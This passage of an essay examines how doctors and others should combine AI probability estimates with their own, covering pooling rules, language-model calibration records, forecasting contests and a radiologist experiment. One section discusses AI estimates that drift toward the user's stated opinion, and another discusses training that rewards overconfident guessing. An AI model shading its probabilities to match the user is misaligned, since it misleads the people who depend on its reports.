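The average is right only in the last row, where the disagreement is about judgment rather than information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) similarly says that some kind of average makes sense if the experts' evidence is mostly the same, but that we should do something more like adding up the evidence if it is mostly separate. In the third row, the doctor's evidence also points towards the disease, yet the averages keep the doctor below the AI's 0.80. If two detectives with different clues are each 80% confident that the same suspect is guilty, any average leaves the credence at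 0.80, while starting from even odds and combining the clues raises it to 0.94.

Weatherson confirms the figure of 0.90 with an example about marbles. One expert sees a jar of ten marbles that includes the marked one, and seven of them are white. The other sees the marked marble with nine fresh ones from the urn, and eight of those ten are white. Anyone who hears the two credences can infer the number of white marbles in each jar. Conditionalizing on those numbers gives the same result as multiplying. A person who prefers 0.75 therefore has to reject conditionalizing on a count of marbles, not just on what experts say.

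The starting point matters as well. If the shared prior wasn't 0.5, then both credences already include it, and multiplying them counts it twice. The remedy is to divide by the prior odds once:

new odds = the doctor's odds × the AI's odds ÷ the prior odds.

Two people with separate evidence put the probability of a disease at 0.70 and 0.80. If the prior probability was 0.20, both have found strong evidence for the disease, and the combined credence is 0.97. If the prior was 0.90, both have found evidence against it, and the combined credence is 0.51. Averaging gives 0.75 in both cases.

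The result of multiplying also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people both give a dry day a probability of 1/2. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other reverses those two figures. Multiplying over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the dry day at 0.50. Multiplying over all three possibilities raises it to 0.69, because the two disagree about the kind of rain. Geometric pooling is affected less and gives 0.51. If an AI reports probabilities for several diseases, the doctor would have to decide whether the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's own given each separate disease, or only given whether the patient is ill.

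### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are too cautious

The average of calibrated forecasts usually isn't calibrated. Suppose half of 1,000 patients are ill, and two AIs each give every patient a 0.8 or 0.2 probability of being ill. Both AIs are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent.

| Reports | Patients | Ill | Frequency | Average of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 320 | 0.94 | 0.8 |
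| One 0.8 and one 0.2 | 320 | 160 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Both 0.2 | 340 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.2 |

When the average is 0.8, 94% of the patients are ill. The average is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are less extreme than the frequencies justify. Someone who took the averages at face value would expect a Brier score of 0.189, but the actual score is 0.131. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that for linear pools with fixed weights, this gap is twice the average disagreement between the forecasts. Here the disagreement, measured as the forecasts' mean squared distance from the average, is 0.029. Disagreement makes the average look more uncertain but also makes it more accurate.

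The Brier score of 0.131 is still better than the 0.160 that either AI scores alone, so a hospital that knows nothing about how the systems are related gains something by averaging them. But a doctor who starts treatment only above a probability of 0.85 would treat none of these patients.

Averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasters. Suppose two forecasters always say 0 or 1 and are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time, and when they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. Averaging therefore removes most of their overconfidence. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the subject, reports that Stephen Hora found this benefit in 2004 in both theory and data, but that it can disappear if the forecasters are too similar. If the two always make the same mistakes, their average will still be 0 or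 1 and still be right only 80% of the time. Whether averaging helps depends on how calibrated the forecasters are and whether they share evidence.

A common remedy for underconfidence is extremizing, which pushes the average towards 0 or 1. One way is to raise the odds of the geometric pool to some power. For the doctor at 0.70 and the AI at 0.80, squaring the pool's odds gives odds of 9.33, the same as multiplicative pooling, and a power of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.84. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, the less the experts' information overlaps, the more we should extremize. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites evidence from Barbara Mellers and colleagues that extremizing improved group forecasts of international events. But it also criticizes such adjustments as ad hoc, because people first take an average that doesn't suit the way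 forecasters use information, then try to correct the resulting bias without learning much about its cause.

Pushing towards the nearest end of the scale can even be a mistake. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) redefines extremizing as moving away from the average outcome. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI with separate evidence both reach 0.20. Their average is 0.20, and a rule that pushes towards the nearest extreme would lower it. But both have found evidence *for* the disease. Correcting for the prior,

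new odds = 1/4 × 1/4 ÷ 1/19 ≈ 1.19, and new probability ≈ 0.54.

### Pooling as a shortcut

One can accept all this and still pool opinions because conditionalizing is too hard. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, share Roussos's doubt that people can always conditionalize on someone's opinion, and add that software may not have time for the full calculation. They want a simple rule that gives the same result as conditionalizing whenever possible, and argue that multiplying does this for an important class of questions.

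Their example is a coin of unknown bias. You and a friend both start by regarding every bias as equally likely. You toss it 20 times and get 5 heads, and your friend tosses it another 20 times and gets 15. Between you, you have seen 20 heads in 40 tosses, so you should both be fairly confident that the coin is close to fair. Averaging your two sets of credences instead produces one peak near a quarter and another near three quarters. The average puts the probability that the bias is between 0.4 and 0.6 at less than 0.1, when the full evidence supports about 0.8. Multiplying the credences for each possible bias gives exactly the right answer. Both methods give a probability of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads, so a person who looked only at that number wouldn't notice the difference.

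Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that multiplying is equivalent to learning the other person's evidence if the two bodies of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and the other person started by treating the hypotheses as equally likely. If they started with a different prior and you know what it was, you can divide it out. If you don't know, multiplying combines the two priors along with the evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg think this can be right if you respect the other person's judgment and regard their prior as the result of experience that you lack. That is plausible for an AI trained on many earlier patients, unless the doctor's own prior comes from the same published studies. Multiplying repeatedly with the same source also double-counts the first round's evidence, unless someone keeps track of it.

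Elkin and Pettigrew think that no single rule for combining probabilities suits every purpose. An official who knows nothing about a subject might ask several experts and average their probabilities. This guarantees a better score than picking an expert at random. But if the official would adopt either expert's probability on hearing it alone, no prior credences would make the average the right response to two experts who might disagree. An official who only wants to avoid relying on the wrong expert can reasonably take the average, but one who knows that the experts ran separate studies can do better than averaging.

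Weatherson is more critical, and rejects pooling as a replacement for conditionalizing, as a constraint on what conditionalizing may recommend, and even as an approximation to it. To show that better approximations exist, Weatherson varies the marble example so that the two experts' jars have some marbles in common. Let k be the share of the evidence that is separate. The exact answers turn out to be very close to

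(1 − k) × the geometric pool + k × the multiplicative pool.

For a doctor at 0.70 and an AI at 0.80 with half of their evidence in common, this gives about 0.83. The objection to pooling as an approximation is weaker than it sounds, because this approximation is itself an average of two pools. The approximation adds k, so the user has to estimate how much of the evidence is separate before combining the numbers.

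The formula also works only with an even prior and two equally well-informed experts. In Weatherson's example with 20 and ten marbles, a better approximation is to follow whichever expert has the clearly stronger view. The number of possible overlaps roughly doubles with each additional expert, and Weatherson leaves open how to simplify them.

Weatherson also leaves open what to do when the experts know each other's credences and still disagree. A doctor who tells the AI their own estimate before asking for its probability creates a version of this problem, because the AI's answer may already reflect the doctor's opinion. Averaging the two probabilities equally would then give the doctor's opinion extra weight.

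## How well calibrated AI probability estimates are

All these ways of combining probabilities take the AI's number as given. There are several ways to get that number from a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they can give different probabilities for the same answer. How a doctor should interpret any of these probabilities depends on how such numbers have compared with actual outcomes.

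### Getting a probability from a language model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measures based on these probabilities from the confidence a model states and from agreement between its repeated answers.

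The token method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.35, so length alone can give an answer a low number. Many researchers therefore take the geometric mean, which would be 0.9 here. For yes-or-no questions, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) divides the probability of the token "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If these are 0.30 and 0.10, the result is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

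One can ask a model to state its confidence as a number. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows a model its own answer and asks how confident it is, from 0 to 100. It also tests a mixed method, which asks the model whether the answer is true or false and uses the probability of the token for "true". One can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If 14 out of 20 answers are the same, the confidence in that answer is 0.70.

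These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability belongs to a particular wording, so a model might give "heart attack" 0.45 and "myocardial infarction" 0.45, although a doctor would want the combined 0.90 for the diagnosis. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has perfect agreement. Agreement is especially misleading for forecasts, because a model could answer "yes" to a question about rain 20 times out of 20 and still state a probability of 0.60 when asked for one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the token probability and the stated number as separate measurements, and doesn't assume that either equals the probability a Bayesian calculation would give.

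Even a single method of measuring a model's confidence can give very different results. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text in front of it. The answer's token score averaged 0.149 when it followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The chance that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 0.57 to 0.76, while for stated confidence it was 0.70 throughout. Stated confidence therefore looked better than token scores with the bare question and worse with the original prompt, and many researchers don't report which text they used.

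The expert principle refers to "the AI's credence in p" as if there were only one such number. A doctor doesn't have to decide which number is the real credence if they always obtain the report in the same way and check the track record of reports obtained that way, much as people use a barometer.

### Reading and correcting a record

A reliability table groups forecasts by their stated probability and counts how often the events happened. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models. All the questions closed after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the outcomes. Merging Nel's ten groups into five gives this table for Claude Opus 4.5:

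| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average stated | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 68 | 0.10 | 13 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 73 | 0.30 | 25 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.34 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 53 | 0.69 | 34 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 36 | 0.91 | 25 | 0.69 |

The model was overconfident at both ends. Researchers often summarize such a table by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each row. The error is about 0.10 here and 0.12 with Nel's ten rows, so it depends partly on how one groups the forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some gap by chance, because each row contains so few forecasts.

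Nel reports much larger errors for the other four models, the worst being 0.395 for GPT-5.2, and concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The data don't support this conclusion. The prompt asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and then for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number above 0.5 on 299 of the 300 questions. If we read those numbers as predictions of "yes", only 41% were correct, yet 65% of its written answers were. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two figures are 66% and 69%. GPT-5.2 had probably often answered "no" and then stated its confidence in that "no". It was still overconfident, since its written answers were wrong 28% of the time when it stated more than 90% confidence, but much of the reported error seems to come from the wording of the prompt.

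Someone with a reliability table can correct future reports. The obvious method is to replace each stated probability with the frequency in its row, but small rows make those frequencies unreliable. A common alternative, Platt scaling, fits one smooth curve to all the past forecasts. In terms of odds, the formula in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) amounts to

new odds = c × (stated odds)^a,

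with a and c chosen to give the best score on those forecasts. An a below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, and c shifts them all up or down. For Claude Opus 4.5, a = 0.5 and c = 0.72 roughly reproduce the top and bottom rows of the table. A stated probability of 0.90 has odds of 9, so

new odds = 0.72 × √9 = 2.16, and new probability = 2.16 / 3.16 ≈ 0.68.

A report of 0.10 becomes 0.19, and one of 0.20 would become 0.26. The fit is worse in the middle. It turns 0.50 into 0.42, where the table has 0.34, and 0.69 into 0.52, where the table has 0.64. With so few forecasts, chance could account for much of the difference.

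Other systems need the opposite correction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that combines several independent runs of a language model. The coefficient that best fit its forecasts on past questions was 2.27, which would turn 0.80 into about 0.96. This is not surprising, because combined forecasts are often too cautious, as with the average of two calibrated AIs. The developers decided against using the coefficient because it might suit only the questions they had fitted it to. Their caution was reasonable, since when Yuan and colleagues applied Platt scaling to a forecasting system based on GPT-5.1, its Brier score got 1.7% worse.

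### Contests between people and AI

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time.

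| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the spring round, 173 bots forecast 297 questions about events in the following months, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus chose the bot team by results on the other questions, which kept it from picking bots that were merely lucky on the shared ones. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could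 have been slightly better.

A doctor who asks one chatbot a question gets a single bot's answer rather than that team's. The best single bot scored −4.51 in the spring, when nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. By the summer, only four professionals did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the test could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on this test, against 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The best system in July, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.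 But the comparison extrapolates from the superforecasters' most recent predictions for the test, which they made in 2024. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that the two groups are equally good.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that AI systems that rely on market prices change their forecasts whenever the market moves, even when the news doesn't justify it. It adds that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but that lead had nearly disappeared by spring 2026.

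These contests measure overall accuracy. A grossly miscalibrated team could hardly keep up with professionals, but the score doesn't show whether events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) tested this for football matches, using the average forecasts of seven model versions. The forecast probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win broadly matched how often each occurred, with deviations in several ranges but no consistent bias. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The result they rated most likely occurred in 49.8% of matches in the least confident group, rising to 73.1% in the most confident.

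*Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) tested AI systems on a more routine task, and the results were less reassuring. The systems judged whether police reports of road accidents mentioned certain factors, such as a vehicle defect, and 2,465 of their answers were compared with human labels. Calibration differed between models, and the best-calibrated model was not the most accurate one. A hospital that buys the most accurate model therefore still has to check its calibration.

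### How training changes calibration

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. If the reward depends only on correctness, the training doesn't penalize guessing or unjustified confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in this way on questions that require information from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37, and its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. We would expect these figures from a model that states a confidence of nearly 1 every time.

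Ma and colleagues tracked a model during training and found that its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence increased. Their mathematical explanation is that when training rewards only correctness, a model can get the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer to each practice problem. On a slightly different problem, it may then put nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

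Damani and colleagues changed the reward to include a Brier score. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and that result. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

This is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average and stating 1 earns only 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic score, another proper score, lacks this second property. With p = 0.6, an accurately stated confidence would earn

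0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07.

An obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, so the reward would favour it.

With the new reward, the calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.03 and accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 62%. But Ma and colleagues found that the same method reduced accuracy in their mathematics tests. They prove that when a model is overconfident, the adjustments that most improve its accuracy tend to conflict with those that improve its calibration. This is consistent with the calculation above, which concerns the best possible result rather than how training gets there. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. They also compare the confidence with the share of the model's repeated attempts that were right, which is a less noisy target than a single success or failure. This reduced the calibration error from 0.435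 to 0.128 and kept the gain in accuracy from ordinary training.

Developers can also train models directly on forecasts of real events. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that this cut calibration error from 0.174 to 0.053. *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses the logarithmic score for this training. The score is safe here because the question fixes the event, so a model can't increase its reward by picking an easier answer.

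### Questions unlike those in the record

An AI's calibration record is useful for a new question only if the question resembles the old ones. The model that Damani and colleagues trained to a calibration error of 0.03 had an average calibration error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions. The model trained only on correctness still did much worse, with an error of 0.46.

Mathematics provides a more extreme case. In August 2026, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then worked on them for nearly three weeks. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was defective. The model's stated probabilities for the remaining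 87 averaged 0.617, and it settled nine of them.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Settled | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.80 and above | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would have earned. The model chose the conjectures itself, but this doesn't excuse the result, because a calibrated forecaster would be right about half the time or more on questions it had chosen for that reason. (It does mean that the experiment tells us nothing about stated probabilities below 0.5.)

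This breaks the expert principle, since nobody who knew the table would have a credence of 0.80 given a report of 0.80. It also breaks Total Trust, which would require a credence of at least 0.5 given any of these reports. But the reports are still evidence, because higher probabilities went with more successes. Three of the nine settled conjectures had been given a probability of 0.80 or more, compared with six of the 78 others, which is a likelihood ratio of about 4.3. A mathematician who started at 0.10 should therefore move to about 0.33 after a report of 0.80 or more.

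The mathematician can make that correction only after someone has collected the results. A correction fitted to one kind of question may be wrong for another, so *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* also tries a version with a separate correction for each source of questions. The doctor has the same problem with a rare disease that hardly appears in the AI's record.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

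An AI's probabilities for related questions may be inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues asked a GPT-5.1 system with access to news searches how likely each of 1,587 events was to happen and, separately for nearly all of them, how likely it was not to happen. The two probabilities should add up to 1. The average squared error was 0.047, so the sums typically missed 1 by about 0.2. The errors were larger when the system gave probabilities for several options, exactly one of which had to happen.

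*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. The model GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a share price one day ahead, for each of 100 combinations of share and day. In 48 of them, someone betting at the model's probabilities could have guaranteed a profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked, and in six, at least 1%. Rounding could explain a profit of no more than 0.005%.

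de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, writes that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, has more recent systems in mind than GPT-5.1. But a system can follow the rule within one answer and break it when someone asks the related questions in separate conversations.

Reflection, the version of the expert principle that covers all of the AI's credences, fails when the AI's reports contradict each other. If the AI gives a disease a probability of 0.70 in one conversation and gives its absence 0.50 in another, a doctor who knows both numbers can't adopt both, because their credences in the disease and its absence must add up to 1. The doctor might still satisfy the expert principle for either report alone. They are in a similar position to someone with two forecasters, one giving the disease 0.70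 and the other 0.50, except that both forecasts come from the same system.

The reports can be made consistent by changing them as little as possible, but this may spoil a good one. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an AI gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. That is impossible, because anyone who wins by 5% also wins by 1%. The nearest consistent pair is 0.45 and 0.45. If 0.40 was correct for the first question, the repair has made that number worse. The total of the two Brier scores improves whatever happens, though:

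| Result | Total score with 0.40 and 0.50 | Total score with 0.45 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses, or wins by less than 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

So the repair is a good idea for someone who cares equally about both questions, but it may not help a doctor who needs only one of the answers. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the repair improved the Brier score on the original questions by 2.8%. Training a second model to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them together improved the score by 9.3% and removed more than 80% of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%.

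### Errors that several models share

A doctor might try to protect themselves by asking several AIs. This works only as far as the AIs make different mistakes. Suppose their errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical. Averaging n of them leaves a share of the original squared error equal to

r + (1 − r) / n.

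Models that learned from much the same text and read the same news are likely to have correlated errors, which limits how much averaging their estimates can help. If the AIs are equally accurate and the correlation between any two AIs' errors is 0.6, averaging two estimates leaves 80% of a single AI's error variance, averaging ten leaves 64%, and no number can bring it below 60%.

The contests fit this pattern, though they don't measure the correlation. In the spring round at Metaculus, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear gain from going beyond two. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The accident reports provide a direct example of a shared error. One of the two leading general-purpose models and a system built for the task both overstated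 how often the factors were present, so averaging their estimates would leave the bias in place.

The expert principle can still hold for each AI individually when their errors are shared, so a doctor might reasonably adopt 0.80 from whichever one they asked. The mistake is to treat the second report as new evidence, as multiplicative pooling does. Starting from even odds, three independent reports of 0.80 support a probability of 64/65, or about 0.98. If the second and third AIs only repeat the first, its report screens off theirs and the doctor should stay at 0.80. The guru principle gives the same answer, because the first AI's credence should hardly change after it learns of reports that contain nothing new.

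Yuan and colleagues found that combining ten runs of the same system improved its Brier score by 6.6%, because the runs differed at random. But combining runs can't remove a mistake that the system makes every time.

### Estimates that follow the user

The AI's estimate can also depend on what the doctor has already told it. Suppose it would report 0.20 on its own, but moves halfway towards any opinion the user expresses. A doctor who mentions their own estimate of 0.40 gets 0.30, and a colleague who mentions 0.80 for the same patient gets 0.50. If the first doctor then takes the simple average of 0.40 and 0.30, they end at 0.35, which gives the AI's independent estimate a weight of only a quarter.

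This breaks the expert principle, because two doctors with the same evidence can't both be right to adopt the different numbers they received. The doctor's starting point affects the AI's report, even though complete deference was supposed to make it irrelevant. In the extreme case, where the AI repeats the doctor's own opinion, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the doctor learns nothing from it.

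An AI is sometimes right to move its probability towards the user's. A competent doctor's opinion, for example, is evidence that an AI without the doctor's observations should take into account. A hospital can check whether the AI moves too far by recording its probability before and after it receives the doctor's estimate, for patients whose diagnosis later becomes known. If the second set of probabilities has a worse Brier score, the AI is giving the doctors' opinions too much weight.

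Direct evidence about stated probabilities is mixed. Kim and Kang cite a 2026 finding that a chat model's confidence in an answer is lower when the prompt presents that answer as the user's instead of the model's, which is the opposite of flattery. When they gave small models answers to rate in their own experiment, the models' stated confidence differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones. A doctor who suggests a diagnosis and asks how likely it is might therefore get a similar number whether or not the diagnosis is right. It is safer to ask for the AI's probabilities first and mention one's own opinion later, if at all.

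### When nobody learns the outcome

All the calibration checks described here need known outcomes. The Metaculus questions resolve within months, but nobody can yet score a forecast about 2050, and nobody can observe whether a patient who had surgery would have recovered without it.

Medical records can also mislead because the AI's estimates affect which outcomes people see. If doctors order a biopsy only when the AI's probability is above 0.25, they may never learn how many patients below that figure had the disease. If the AI correctly warns that a patient is likely to have a heart attack and treatment then prevents it, the warning will look like a false alarm.

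Checking whether very small probabilities are well calibrated takes very large samples. If an AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.001 probability of being ill and none of them is, the true rate could still be as high as 0.003. A hospital would need many thousands of patients to tell whether the true rate was 0.001 or 0.002.

Consistency is easier to test than calibration, because anyone can compare an AI's answers to related questions without waiting for the events. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. But passing a consistency test proves little by itself. An AI that gave every disease a probability of 0.5, and its absence 0.5, would always pass the check that the two sum to 1. Even when there are many outcomes to check against, a good record does not by itself show that an AI's reports are sincere.

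## How people combine AI probabilities with their own

Even if an AI's probabilities are sincere and well calibrated, a doctor still has to combine them with their own knowledge of the patient, usually within minutes and without a table of likelihood ratios. If people combine the two badly enough, partly deferring to the AI will lead to worse probabilities than either adopting its figure or never looking at it.

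A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. Those averages don't explain what people were doing wrong. In some newer experiments, participants give a probability both with and without the AI's advice, so researchers can compare how far the advice shifts their probabilities with how far it should.

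### Radiologists with and without AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each of a list of conditions. It uses only the image, whereas radiologists normally also have a clinical history, which includes the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw the history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither alongside the X-ray. For each patient, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability of each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

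*A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting data, which cover 324 past patients and 104 conditions. The main analysis is about two broad conditions for which the AI gives a probability: airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and any abnormality of the heart and the central part of the chest.

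Radiologists differ a lot in skill, so the researchers had each of them work both with and without the AI. One group of 159 assessed 60 patients once each, 15 with each combination of information. Another 33 assessed 60 patients four times, with different information each time and at least two weeks between sessions so they had time to forget the cases. The last 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

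Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read every X-ray along with the patient's history. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 0.5. Accuracy in this experiment means agreement with that panel, whose members could make the same mistake. The main results changed little when the researchers determined the correct answers in several other ways.

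The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists at reading the images. Showing them its probabilities shrank the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but didn't improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4%. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The AI's probabilities made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had been confident that the condition was absent less accurate. A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI would not expect any of its reports to make their judgments worse, so the radiologists must have misused some of the reports.

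### Two readings of the same picture

To identify the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues first had to estimate what the radiologists should have believed. They trained a statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's probabilities and the ones the radiologist had given without it. This model provides the Bayesian benchmark, because it estimates how often the condition is present for each combination of the two. The researchers then looked at what the same radiologist said about the same patient after seeing the AI's probabilities, and fitted a formula with two weights:

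new odds = (the AI's likelihood ratio)^b × (the radiologist's own odds)^d.

For a Bayesian, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio is calculated among patients who look the same to the radiologist. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means they gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion. Its likelihood ratio also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, even though both had looked at the same X-ray.

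It may seem that one error should make up for the other. Someone who might be counting the same shadow on the lung twice is right to discount the AI's report. But a fixed discount can only make a report's effect smaller, and overlapping evidence can reverse its direction. Suppose a condition is present in 10% of X-rays, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow is at 0.50. The AI reports 0.30. Compared with 10%, this looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of (3/7) ÷ (1/9), or about 3.9. With the weights above,

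new odds = 3.9^0.26 × 1^0.88 ≈ 1.42, and new probability ≈ 0.59.

But the AI's 0.30 already accounts for the shadow. Suppose that, among patients whose X-rays lead this radiologist to 0.50, the AI reports 0.30 half as often for those who have the condition as for those who don't. The right likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and the radiologist should lower their probability to 0.33. The experiment shows the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 0.2 and 0.6, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than they had without it, while the Bayesian benchmark fell.

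Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings into three groups by comparing the AI's report alone with what it added to the radiologist's view. In the bottom row, the groups are weighted by size.

| What the AI's report suggests taken alone | Share of readings | Change in average error | Change for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
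| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| All | 100% | about 0 | about −0.08 |

The average error was about 0.22, so perfect use of the AI would have removed roughly a third of it. The radiologists gained nothing overall because their losses on three quarters of the readings cancelled out their gains on the rest.

Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and those were the cases in which it helped them most clearly. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that fear of being sued made them willing to raise a probability after seeing the AI's but not to lower one.

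The AI's effect also varied among radiologists, about 48% of whom were more accurate with it than without it. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit, but Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy. This makes sense if the weight people give an AI depends on how accurate they think they are.

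### Giving each case to one reader

If radiologists can't combine the two opinions well, a hospital could decide for each patient whose opinion to use. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for airspace opacity. The AI reads every X-ray first. The hospital uses the AI's probability to decide whether to accept the AI's answer, send the X-ray to a radiologist who sees that probability, or send it to one who doesn't. A radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient with or without the AI. The best choice depends on how harmful it is to miss a case.

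If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should read 51% of the X-rays, most of them without seeing the AI's probability. The most accurate policy leads to fewer costly errors than sending every X-ray to an unaided radiologist, and saves $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time.

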